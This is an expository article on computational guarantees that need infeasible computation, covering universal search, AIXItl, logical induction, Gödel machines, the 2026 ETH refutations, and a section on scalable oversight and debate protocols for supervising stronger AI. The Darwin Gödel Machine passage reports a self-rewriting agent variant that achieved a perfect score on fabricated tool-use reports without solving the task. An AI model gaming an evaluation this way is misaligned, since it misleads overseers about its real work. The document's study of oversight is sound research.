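# Verification guarantees that need infeasible computation: universal search, learning theory, interactive proofs and AI oversight

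## What a guarantee promises and what it costs

In computer science, a guarantee is a theorem that a procedure will succeed whenever certain conditions hold. For example, there may be a proof that a search procedure finds an answer if one exists, or that a checking procedure almost never accepts a false claim. Some of these theorems have no direct use because the procedure, or one of the parties taking part in it, needs more computation than anyone will ever have. Theorists have known of examples for about half a century. These examples matter more now that researchers are looking for guarantees about the oversight of AI systems, where a proof that a procedure succeeds is of little use if nobody can run it.

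### How running time grows

Computational complexity theory studies the resources, chiefly time and memory, that a computation needs. Theorists express running time as a function of n, the size of the input, such as the number of digits in a number or of cities on a map. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares multiplying numbers with factoring them. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest method known when he wrote for splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors took about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on that gap.

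A running time is polynomial if some fixed power of n bounds it, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if n sits in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ, so that each unit added to the input multiplies the work. On a machine that takes a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
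| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps with the right-hand column. A machine a million times faster could handle inputs only about 20 units larger in the same time.

Theorists usually call a procedure efficient if its running time is polynomial. Aaronson gives the obvious objection to this convention, which is that a procedure taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet anyone would prefer the exponential one. It is faster at every input size from 2 up to roughly 30 trillion, and beyond that both take too long to run. The convention survives because such running times rarely arise. Polynomial time has matched efficiency in practice so often that theorists grew comfortable treating the two as the same. The convention is also technically convenient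 because a polynomial-time procedure that calls another polynomial-time procedure still runs in polynomial time overall.

Asymptotic notation describes how a procedure's running time grows with the input size n. A running time is O(n²), read "order n squared", if there are fixed numbers c and n₀ such that the procedure takes at most c × n² steps on every input of size n₀ or larger. The definition does not limit c or n₀, so c might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound might apply only to inputs too large to write down. For example, a procedure that takes 2¹⁰⁰ × n steps is asymptotically faster than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower on every input smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. An input of that size is far more data than all the world's computers can store.

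### Why checking can be cheap when finding is not

If someone encrypts a message with a secret 64-bit key, a computer can quickly test a candidate key by decrypting the message with it and checking whether the result makes sense. But there are 2⁶⁴ possible keys, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion a second takes about 585 years.

The volunteer network distributed.net has run searches of this kind, described on its page *Project RC5*. Its members' computers found a 56-bit key in October 1997 after 250 days, and a 64-bit key in July 2002 after 1,757 days. The second search needed a great many volunteers, because testing a billion keys a second for 1,757 days would have covered less than one per cent of the 64-bit keys. According to the announcement on the mailing list Information Security News, the winning key came from an ordinary Pentium III in Tokyo. Broken scripts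 kept anyone from noticing it for a month. distributed.net then sent the key to RSA Labs, which had set the challenge, for confirmation. RSA Labs confirmed it, which requires only one trial decryption even though the search had taken years.

Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly. Without a list, it could try every group of 300, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

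The classes P and NP capture this contrast. P contains the problems that some procedure can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which a procedure can recognise a correct solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution may be to find. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds. It is still open in December 2026, and nearly all complexity theorists expect the answer to be no. Tens of thousands of problems in NP, including the friends problem, are equivalent in that a polynomial-time method for any one would yield one for all of them.

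PSPACE contains every problem that some procedure can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it runs. It includes NP, because a machine can try candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory each time. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a game with a polynomial number of moves. A solution is a strategy with a reply to every move the opponent might make. Writing it out in full may take exponentially many lines, so handing over the solution to be checked no longer works as it does for a key or a list of friends.

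### Guarantees that nobody can use

A computationally empty guarantee is a true guarantee whose promised success needs more computation than is available at any input size of interest. Exponential running time alone does not make a guarantee empty, since 2ⁿ steps are feasible if the inputs of interest have size 30. The amount of computation available also changes over time. A search through 2⁶⁴ keys was a five-year project in 2002 and would be a smaller one now. Some guarantees are therefore borderline, but most of the cases that theorists argue about are not close to the border. The infeasible computation can arise in four places.

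One source of infeasible computation is a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of a program, as in Leonid Levin's universal search. The method divides its time among all possible programs. For problems whose solutions it can check, it is slower than the best program only by a constant factor, but that factor typically doubles with every bit of the best program's length. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is very short, the factor is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It does not depend on the input, so asymptotic notation drops it. In Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003), Fortnow conceded that the constants "go beyond huge".

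A guarantee may also require an honest party with unlimited computing power. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker verifier and tries to convince it of a claim. The proof must have completeness, which means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, which means that no cheating prover can get a false one accepted, except with small probability. Soundness against cheating provers with unlimited computation makes the guarantee stronger, because real cheaters have less. But if completeness holds only for an honest prover with unlimited computation, no real prover can do what the proof requires, and the verifier may never accept a true claim.

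A guarantee can also be impractical because of the crossover size, the input size above which an asymptotically faster method beats exhaustive search. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for k-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of constraints with at most k variables each. It refuted a long-standing conjecture that every method must take time exponential in the number of variables. But Szeider calculated from the paper's settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm that attains the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and constraints. No computer's memory could hold an input large enough to benefit from the improvement. The method also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)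 that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, where the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Finally, a good hypothesis or strategy may exist without anyone being able to find it. A theorem that proves only existence gives no running time, so it is easy to overlook how much computation the search would need. A learner may have seen enough examples to rule out every bad rule in some large collection and still have no feasible way to pick out a good one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) raises the same point about games between AI systems, where the existence of a winning strategy for the side with the correct answer does not imply that a training process will find it.

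The theorems are still true, and an infeasible guarantee can still be informative. Aaronson gives an example from a letter Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Results from the 1930s showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof. But a procedure can decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols, by searching all 2ⁿ strings of n bits and checking whether any of them encodes a valid proof. If n is 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended, so the guarantee has no practical use. Yet it shows that the obstacle is time when the length of the proof is limited, whereas no amount of time would be enough without that limit. Gödel could then ask whether a faster procedure could decide the limited question in about n or n² steps, which is close to the modern P versus NP question.

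An infeasible method can rule out an impossibility proof, and its technique is sometimes useful even when the method is too slow to run. But the theorem is not evidence that a practical method is within reach. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a worst-case bound as evidence that a problem is hard in practice, when the inputs people actually meet may be much easier than the hardest ones. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing software copes well with the instances people care about.

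### The problem of overseeing a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weak overseer, such as a person or a smaller AI model, can supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasized using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasized supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that involves both difficulties. A developer trains a language model to read hundreds of pages of company records and report whether the company broke each law on a list. An expert could check the answers by reading all the records, but that would take a lot of expert time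 for one training example.

Most of machine learning relies on experiments, which need cases where the experimenters know the right answer. In the cases that matter most for oversight, they do not. A proof could cover those cases, provided that its assumptions hold. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that high assurance will take formal guarantees as well as observation. The institute wants to know when oversight protocols reward good behaviour, when they provably cannot work, and how large their errors can be.

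Complexity theory already had a theory of weak verifiers and powerful provers, so it offered a way to state such results. Lechner and colleagues observe that most theoretical work on oversight assumes the AI system's advantage over people is largely computational. Early papers on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, assumed that the judge could solve problems in P and the AI systems could solve problems in PSPACE. This assumption led to a striking theorem about how much a weak judge could supervise, but it required an honest debater with computing power that no machine is likely to have.

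Lechner and colleagues also think the picture is wrong for another reason. Under the widely held extended Church–Turing thesis, a (quantum) computer can efficiently simulate any physical process of computation, so even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, they argue that it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. If that is right, a theorem about provers with enormous computing power idealises the wrong advantage, and oversight theory should focus on learning. The argument is persuasive about real systems, but it weakens soundness results less, because overestimating a cheating prover does no harm there.

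Some oversight guarantees depend on quantities other than computing time. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), where a person questions a single model, the guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone has to measure both error rates for each application before the theorem is useful, but measuring them is feasible. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

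Some newer work still relies on infeasible computation. The UK AISI agenda lists open problems about a recent form of debate in which one AI system, the estimator, assigns probabilities to another's claims. The proof that a suitable estimator exists depends on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects that this is unavoidable in general, and asks researchers either to prove that it is or to find natural assumptions under which polynomial time would suffice. For the related problem of estimating the probability of very rare failures, the institute would welcome "even a galactic algorithm", meaning one whose advantages appear only on inputs too large ever to occur.

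## Universal search and the ideal agents built on it

Levin's universal search is a galactic algorithm in this sense. No other method beats it by more than a constant factor, and it takes only a few lines to state. Levin (2021), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in Levin's remark that all search problems reduce to a single one about tiles. In 1972 Levin ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could. Kolmogorov let him include the search in one of the papers.

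### Running every program at once

The search needs a checker that recognises a correct solution and a programming language whose programs are strings of bits. The language must be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, set the procedure out in phases:

1. In phase k, take every program of at most k bits.
2. Run each of them for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps, where l is its length in bits.
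3. If a program produces an output within its limit, check the output, and stop if it solves the problem.
4. If nothing passes the check, begin phase k + 1 and start every program afresh.

Each new phase doubles the time for every program and admits programs one bit longer. The table shows how many steps each program gets in a toy language with only three programs, 0, 10 and 110.

| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Whole phase |
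|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |

Suppose only the program 110 solves the problem, and it needs 4 steps. It succeeds in phase 5, by which time the search has taken at most 53 steps.

The general bound on search time starts with the time taken by a single phase. Phase k runs each program of length l for 2ᵏ × 2⁻ˡ steps. The factor 2⁻ˡ is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses, with heads written as 0 and tails as 1, begins with that program. No program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can begin with at most one program, and the chances for all programs add up to at most 1. The whole phase therefore takes at most 2ᵏ steps.

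Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time for the check. It succeeds in the first phase for which 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t. The limits double from phase to phase, so 2ᵏ is then less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. All the phases through this one take fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps in total, so the search ends within 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. The 4 comes from rounding and from restarting the programs. The 2ˡ is the brute-force factor, the amount by which trying candidates one after another multiplies the running time.

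If an 80-bit program, about as long as ten characters of text, solves a problem in a million steps, the brute-force factor is 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the search needs about 10³⁰ steps. A machine running at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about 38,000 years to complete the search, but could run the program itself in a trillionth of a second.

Asymptotic notation drops the brute-force factor, so if P equals NP, universal search already solves every solvable instance of every NP problem in polynomial time, and nobody needs to know which program solves them. The search runs forever on an instance that has no solution.

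The search can succeed through a short, slow program or a long, fast one, and one extra bit of program length lengthens the search as much as doubling the running time does. Levin therefore measures how hard a solution is to find by the length of a program that produces it plus the logarithm of the program's running time. This measure applies to a single instance, such as finding a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas complexity theory usually defines difficulty only for whole families of problems. A verbose programming language can make the search impractical, because every wasted bit doubles the search time.

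Levin nevertheless doubts that the constants have to be enormous, though he calls this just a feeling. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. He poses the precise open question of whether a complete search problem (one to which all others reduce) has an algorithm that no other can beat tenfold, even on an infinite subset of the inputs. Mathematicians do find very long proofs, but they start with centuries of earlier results and strong ideas about what is worth trying, which a search through all programs lacks.

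Schaul and Schmidhuber describe an unavoidable trade-off in choosing the language: reducing the slowdown requires a less general language, biased towards the problems at hand. They tested a heavily biased language on 100 logical formulas with 250 variables each, where half of the formulas could not be satisfied. The language could express only two existing solvers, one of them with a choice of random seeds, and gave both very short codes. By construction, the search was never more than three times slower than the better solver, but it could not discover a new one. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver takes a middle course by reusing programs that solved earlier problems.

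### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin's method depends on a cheap way to check answers. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed that requirement and the brute-force factor together. His algorithm starts from a program that defines the right answer, however slowly, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

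- Process A gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. When a proof shows that some program always gives the right answer within some time bound, A adds the program and the bound to a list.
- Process B gets 10 per cent and works out what each bound on the list comes to for the input at hand, keeping note of the lowest.
- Process C gets 80 per cent and runs the program with the lowest bound so far, for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, until a program finishes.

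For any program on the list that takes at most t steps, the total time is at most 5 × t, plus d times the time needed to compute the bound, plus c. The factor of 5 arises because process C may narrowly fail to finish in one round and need another round twice as long, which takes up to 2 × t steps. The earlier rounds together take as long again, so C may need 4 × t steps in all. C gets 80 per cent of the total time, and dividing 4 × t by 0.8 gives 5 × t. Hutter points out that a larger share for C would reduce the factor to just above 4.

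Both d and c grow exponentially, d as 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time bound, and c as 2 to the power of the length of the correctness proof. A proof of 1,000 bits would fill only about two lines of text, yet it already makes c more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Process A does not depend on the input, so a user who keeps the list needs to run those steps only once, but even one run is infeasible. The factor of 5 describes the algorithm's speed only when c is small compared with the best program's running time. With a 1,000-bit proof, this happens only on inputs for which the best program itself needs more than about 10³⁰⁰ steps.

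Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that asymptotic notation can mislead badly. He ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs leads to programs that are fast or slow at practical sizes. The evidence he had, including his own algorithm, suggested that they would be slow.

The restriction to programs with correctness proofs also keeps Hutter's theorem from contradicting Manuel Blum's result that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones. An outsider can see that Hutter's algorithm always gives the right answer, but the proof system inside it cannot prove this. Such a proof would also establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

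### Why the slowdown cannot be polynomial

Hutter's algorithm moves the exponential overhead without removing it. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, shows that a universal search whose slowdown is only polynomial in the program's length exists only if P equals NP, and credits the question of whether such a search is possible to Charles Rackoff.

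His proof concerns SAT, the problem of finding a setting of true-or-false variables that satisfies a logical formula. Suppose a search procedure S had a polynomial slowdown. Then whenever a program A of length |A| satisfies a formula of size n in t steps, S would satisfy it in at most t × nᵃ × |A|ᵇ steps, where a and b are fixed numbers.

Let F be any satisfiable formula, and let w be a setting that satisfies it. A program with both F and w written into its code can print w if its input is F and run an exhaustive search otherwise. The program is not much longer than F, so its length is proportional to n. On input F, it only has to compare the input with F and print w, so its running time is also proportional to n. By assumption, S must then satisfy F in about n × nᵃ × nᵇ steps, which is polynomial.

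For every satisfiable formula, there is a program with the answer written in, and the bound on S holds for all programs, so nobody has to find that one. We could therefore decide whether any formula is satisfiable by running S for the polynomial number of steps and checking whether it has produced a satisfying setting. If it has not, there is none. This would be a polynomial-time method for SAT, and every problem in NP translates into SAT, so P would equal NP. Conversely, if P equals NP, a polynomial-time solver for SAT meets the definition of S.

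By the same reasoning, Levin's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on a hard formula. A program that only prints the right setting of m variables is about m bits long, so its brute-force factor is about 2ᵐ, the number of settings exhaustive search would try. Universal search does better only when some short program can exploit the formula's structure.

The fallback makes Trevisan's programs correct on every input, so the argument also applies to Hutter's algorithm. Each program has a correctness proof of polynomial length. If Hutter's additive term were polynomial in the lengths of the program and its proof, P would again equal NP.

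The theorem rules out only polynomial slowdowns. By the same argument, a slowdown between polynomial and exponential would give a subexponential method for SAT, which would not by itself show that P equals NP. So the theorem still allows a slowdown smaller than 2ˡ. But anyone who expects P and NP to differ should also expect any search through all programs to become much slower with each additional bit.

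### A one-way function that contains all others

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would settle P versus NP. Levin's *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (2003) studies complete one-way functions, which are one-way if any function is. With such a function, cryptographers would not have to assume that factoring or any other particular problem is hard.

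Levin's original construction, which Trevisan calls the universal one-way function, also relies on listing programs. It splits an input of n² bits into n blocks of n bits and reads each block as a program followed by some data. It then runs each program on its data for a limited time and outputs each program with its result. Suppose some program of l bits computes a one-way function. A random block begins with that program with probability about 2⁻ˡ, so once there are many more than 2ˡ blocks, at least one very probably begins with it. Inverting the whole output then requires inverting that one-way function.

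Trevisan calculates that if no one-way function has fewer than 200 bits of code, the construction guarantees no security for inputs shorter than 2²⁰⁰ bits. Allowing for the squared input length and the encoding overhead raises his estimate to about 2⁴⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹³⁵) bits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

In theory, a fast method of inverting Levin's function would break every other candidate one-way function, including widely used ciphers such as AES and RSA. But the time needed to turn that method into an attack on another function grows exponentially with the length of that function's code, so AES might still be safe in practice.

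*New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions* (2008) describes Levin's construction as the "useless" kind and looks for more naturally defined functions. Levin had already supplied the first of these, which is based on tiling and does not take machine descriptions as input. Trevisan asked whether any universal one-way function could have a security proof with only polynomial overhead. He constructed an oracle, a black box that all parties can query, relative to which no universal one-way function has such a proof. A relativizing proof still holds when everyone can query the same arbitrary oracle, so no proof of that kind can remove the exponential overhead.

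In his published comments on Trevisan's paper, Oded Goldreich defends Levin's theorems, which he counts among his favourites. He calls the overhead "a secondary consideration" that people raise only after they have understood the proofs. Before that, he says, most of them would have thought the theorems plainly false, but clever researchers forget their surprise and conclude that they have learned nothing. He also says he had always felt that the overhead of enumeration was unavoidable.

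This is a fair defence of the theorems as mathematics, because it was far from obvious that a single search could match every other search up to a constant, or that one explicit function would be one-way if any function is. The defence does not help someone who wants to run the search or encrypt a message, and Goldreich does not suggest that it does.

### AIXItl, an agent that tries every policy

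Several designs for ideal agents use the same technique. In Hutter (2000), *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward in each cycle. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gives every computable environment that fits its experience so far a weight of 2⁻ᑫ, where q is the environment's description length, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute this choice exactly.

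AIXItl is a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. The user limits the length l of the programs it considers, the number of steps t each may take per cycle, and the length of proofs. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own expected reward. AIXItl first goes through every possible proof up to the maximum length and keeps only the programs that some proof shows never overestimate their expected reward. In every cycle after that, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

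AIXItl is guaranteed always to have at least as high a rating as any program within the limits that can be proved, by a short enough proof, never to overstate its own rating. There may be almost 2ˡ⁺¹ programs of up to l bits, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. The initial pass through the proofs takes time exponential in the maximum proof length. With l at 80 and t at a million, a single action takes about as much computation as the 38,000-year search described above. The brute-force factor applies to every action AIXItl takes, but only once per problem in Levin's algorithm.

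The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because a program's rating is only a provable lower limit on the reward it would earn on average over all computable environments. A program may be excellent in the actual environment and still not be selected, either because it gives itself a low rating or because no short proof shows that it never overrates itself. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's later and fuller treatment, describes the ideal as an agent that matches every t-step program while using only t steps itself. Such an agent may not exist, and Hutter settles for one that takes 2ˡ times as long. He says that removing this factor from the original design without giving up universality will probably be very difficult. He still considers the reduction of artificial intelligence to questions about computation to be progress.

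### Logical induction

A mathematician may be fairly confident of a conjecture that nobody has proved. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this confidence, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for good beliefs about unproved statements and gives an algorithm that meets it.

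"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm publishes new prices every day. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy generated by a polynomial-time program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Prices that meet this criterion settle down and become logically consistent in the limit. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm eventually prices the claim that a given late digit is 7 at about 10 cents. It also comes to trust its own future prices, without paradoxes of self-reference.

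The algorithm searches for prices that leave traders almost nothing to gain. On day n it takes the first n strategies from a list of all the polynomial-time ones and runs each under a series of budget limits. It combines these into a mixture, giving the kth strategy with a budget of b dollars the weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. Then it goes through all possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the mixture can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. If the trades involve m statements, testing one set of prices can mean checking 2ᵐ combinations of true and false. Over all the days, the mixture gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. No strategy can make unlimited profits, because the mixture's profits would then be unlimited too.

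The daily search takes a lot of computation, and the weights also allow the algorithm to make enormous mistakes before it corrects them. The steps of the proof imply that the kth strategy, with a budget of b dollars, can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth strategy with a budget of $1, that cap is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. The criterion permits this because the profit is still limited.

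Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can bound how long one must wait for good prices. Suppose one could compute, for each provable statement and any chosen level below $1, a day by which the statement's price had risen above that level. The price of an unprovable statement stays below some such level for good. One could then watch the prices to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no procedure can do. This result applies to every algorithm that meets the criterion, however efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and leave open how its running time trades off against how fast its beliefs improve.

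### The Gödel machine and its successor

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objects that Levin's search and Hutter's algorithms cannot improve their own search procedures. The constants in their running times therefore never shrink, and he estimates that these typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He proposes instead a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites.

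A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its information about the environment, and the utility function it must maximise. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now would yield higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code.

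Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in a particular sense. Carrying on unchanged includes the option of continuing to search and finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better already covers those later rewrites. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement too early. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the optimality is relative to the axioms and utility function that the designer supplied.

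The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever make a switch. Some useful rewrites may have no proof, and the machine has to ignore those. Even where a proof exists, the machine has to find it with its original searcher, a version of Levin's search applied to programs that generate proofs. The slowdown is 1 divided by the probability that the searcher initially gives to the right program. If that program has 30 instructions, each drawn from a set of 100 equally likely ones, the slowdown is 10⁶⁰. The machine can rewrite itself to reduce this slowdown, but only after completing at least one search at the original speed.

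Schmidhuber replies that some useful rewrites have very short proofs. Suppose a machine starts out running AIXItl in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it should abandon AIXItl's long preparations and press the lever. This is right, but it relies heavily on the designer's choice of axioms. Schmidhuber himself ends with the practical question of which theorems to build in so that the machine need not discover them.

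More than twenty years later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, concluded that in practice most changes cannot be proved beneficial. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding agent an extra tool, may or may not help, depending on the task and how the underlying language model was trained. They kept the self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with a test.

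The system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a fixed language model and can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and rewrites its own code to add it. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still runs and can edit code.

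A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the multi-language benchmark Polyglot. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into both agents. The initial agent then solved 19.0 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. Eighty candidates were enough because a trained language model proposed the changes, whereas blindly enumerating edits would have made no progress in 80 attempts.

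In exchange, the system gave up most of what Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees. A score on a sample of tasks is a noisy estimate, and most agents attempted 60 or fewer SWE-bench tasks. A good score also doesn't show whether a better rewrite would have come along later, so the search can get stuck. The archive is meant to reduce that risk, and it seems to have been needed, since the best SWE-bench agent's lineage twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

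The test also measures something narrower than utility. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that better scores on coding tasks mean a better ability to self-improve. This is plausible when self-improvement consists of editing code, but selecting for higher scores does not protect properties that the benchmark leaves out. In a side experiment on fabricated reports of tool use, one variant achieved a perfect score without solving the problem. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, so the system could not rewrite all of itself.

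Later systems address some of these weaknesses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of each clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent that scores poorly can still count as promising if its descendants succeed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the self-modification procedure itself editable. This restores Schmidhuber's idea of a machine with no fixed part, but not his requirement of a proof before each change.

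## Guarantees that start beyond any physical input size

Universal search and its descendants are impractical because they would have to try too many programs. Other algorithms try no programs but are still useless in practice, because their crossover sizes are larger than any input that could exist. Two examples are OpenAI's k-SAT method of October 2026 and a similar one from Anthropic, which refuted one of the most widely used conjectures in complexity theory.

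### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of k-SAT with at most three variables in each constraint, or clause. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings of the n variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 variables, this method reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 10²¹, but its running time still grows exponentially.

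In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit to such improvements. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. If ETH is true, researchers might reduce the base from 1.618 to 1.3 or 1.1, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial running times and would allow an algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps.

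The hypothesis let researchers estimate how hard other problems are. Suppose a translation turns every 3-SAT formula with n variables into a network with about n nodes. Under ETH, no algorithm can then solve the network problem in 2^(o(n)) time, meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than n, because it would also solve 3-SAT too fast. If the translation produces about n² nodes instead, the same argument rules out 2^(o(√N)) time for a network of N nodes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that the literature contains hundreds if not thousands of such lower bounds.

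### The refutation

OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed about six hours later. Both algorithms count all the satisfying settings of a formula, which is harder than finding one, and work for clauses of any fixed length. The proved running time is 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any ε > 0 the running time eventually falls below 2^(εn).

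According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic and OpenAI also released versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found it correct, though for a weaker bound that is still subexponential. Shorter human-readable proofs followed. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions.

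The improvement over exhaustive search grows very slowly with the number of variables, n. For a formula with one variable for each of the 10⁸⁰ (roughly 2²⁶⁶) atoms in the observable universe, log log n / √(log n) is about 0.49, so the exponent would be about half what it is for exhaustive search. The 0.49 must still be multiplied by the constant hidden in the O notation, which is large.

### Where the speed-up begins

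OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on inputs below Szeider's threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has 81. The threshold applies to the version of the algorithm in an appendix to OpenAI's paper. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables, a number with about three billion digits.

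Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, did similar calculations for Anthropic's method and then improved the method. He mostly compared the proved running times with those of the best existing algorithms, which is a stricter test than comparing them with exhaustive search. He estimated his figures from the main term of each bound, so the true crossover sizes are larger.

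| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, appendix | one clause per variable | best known methods | about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses |
| Anthropic | five clauses per variable | exhaustive search | 2²⁷⁵⁶¹⁶ clauses |
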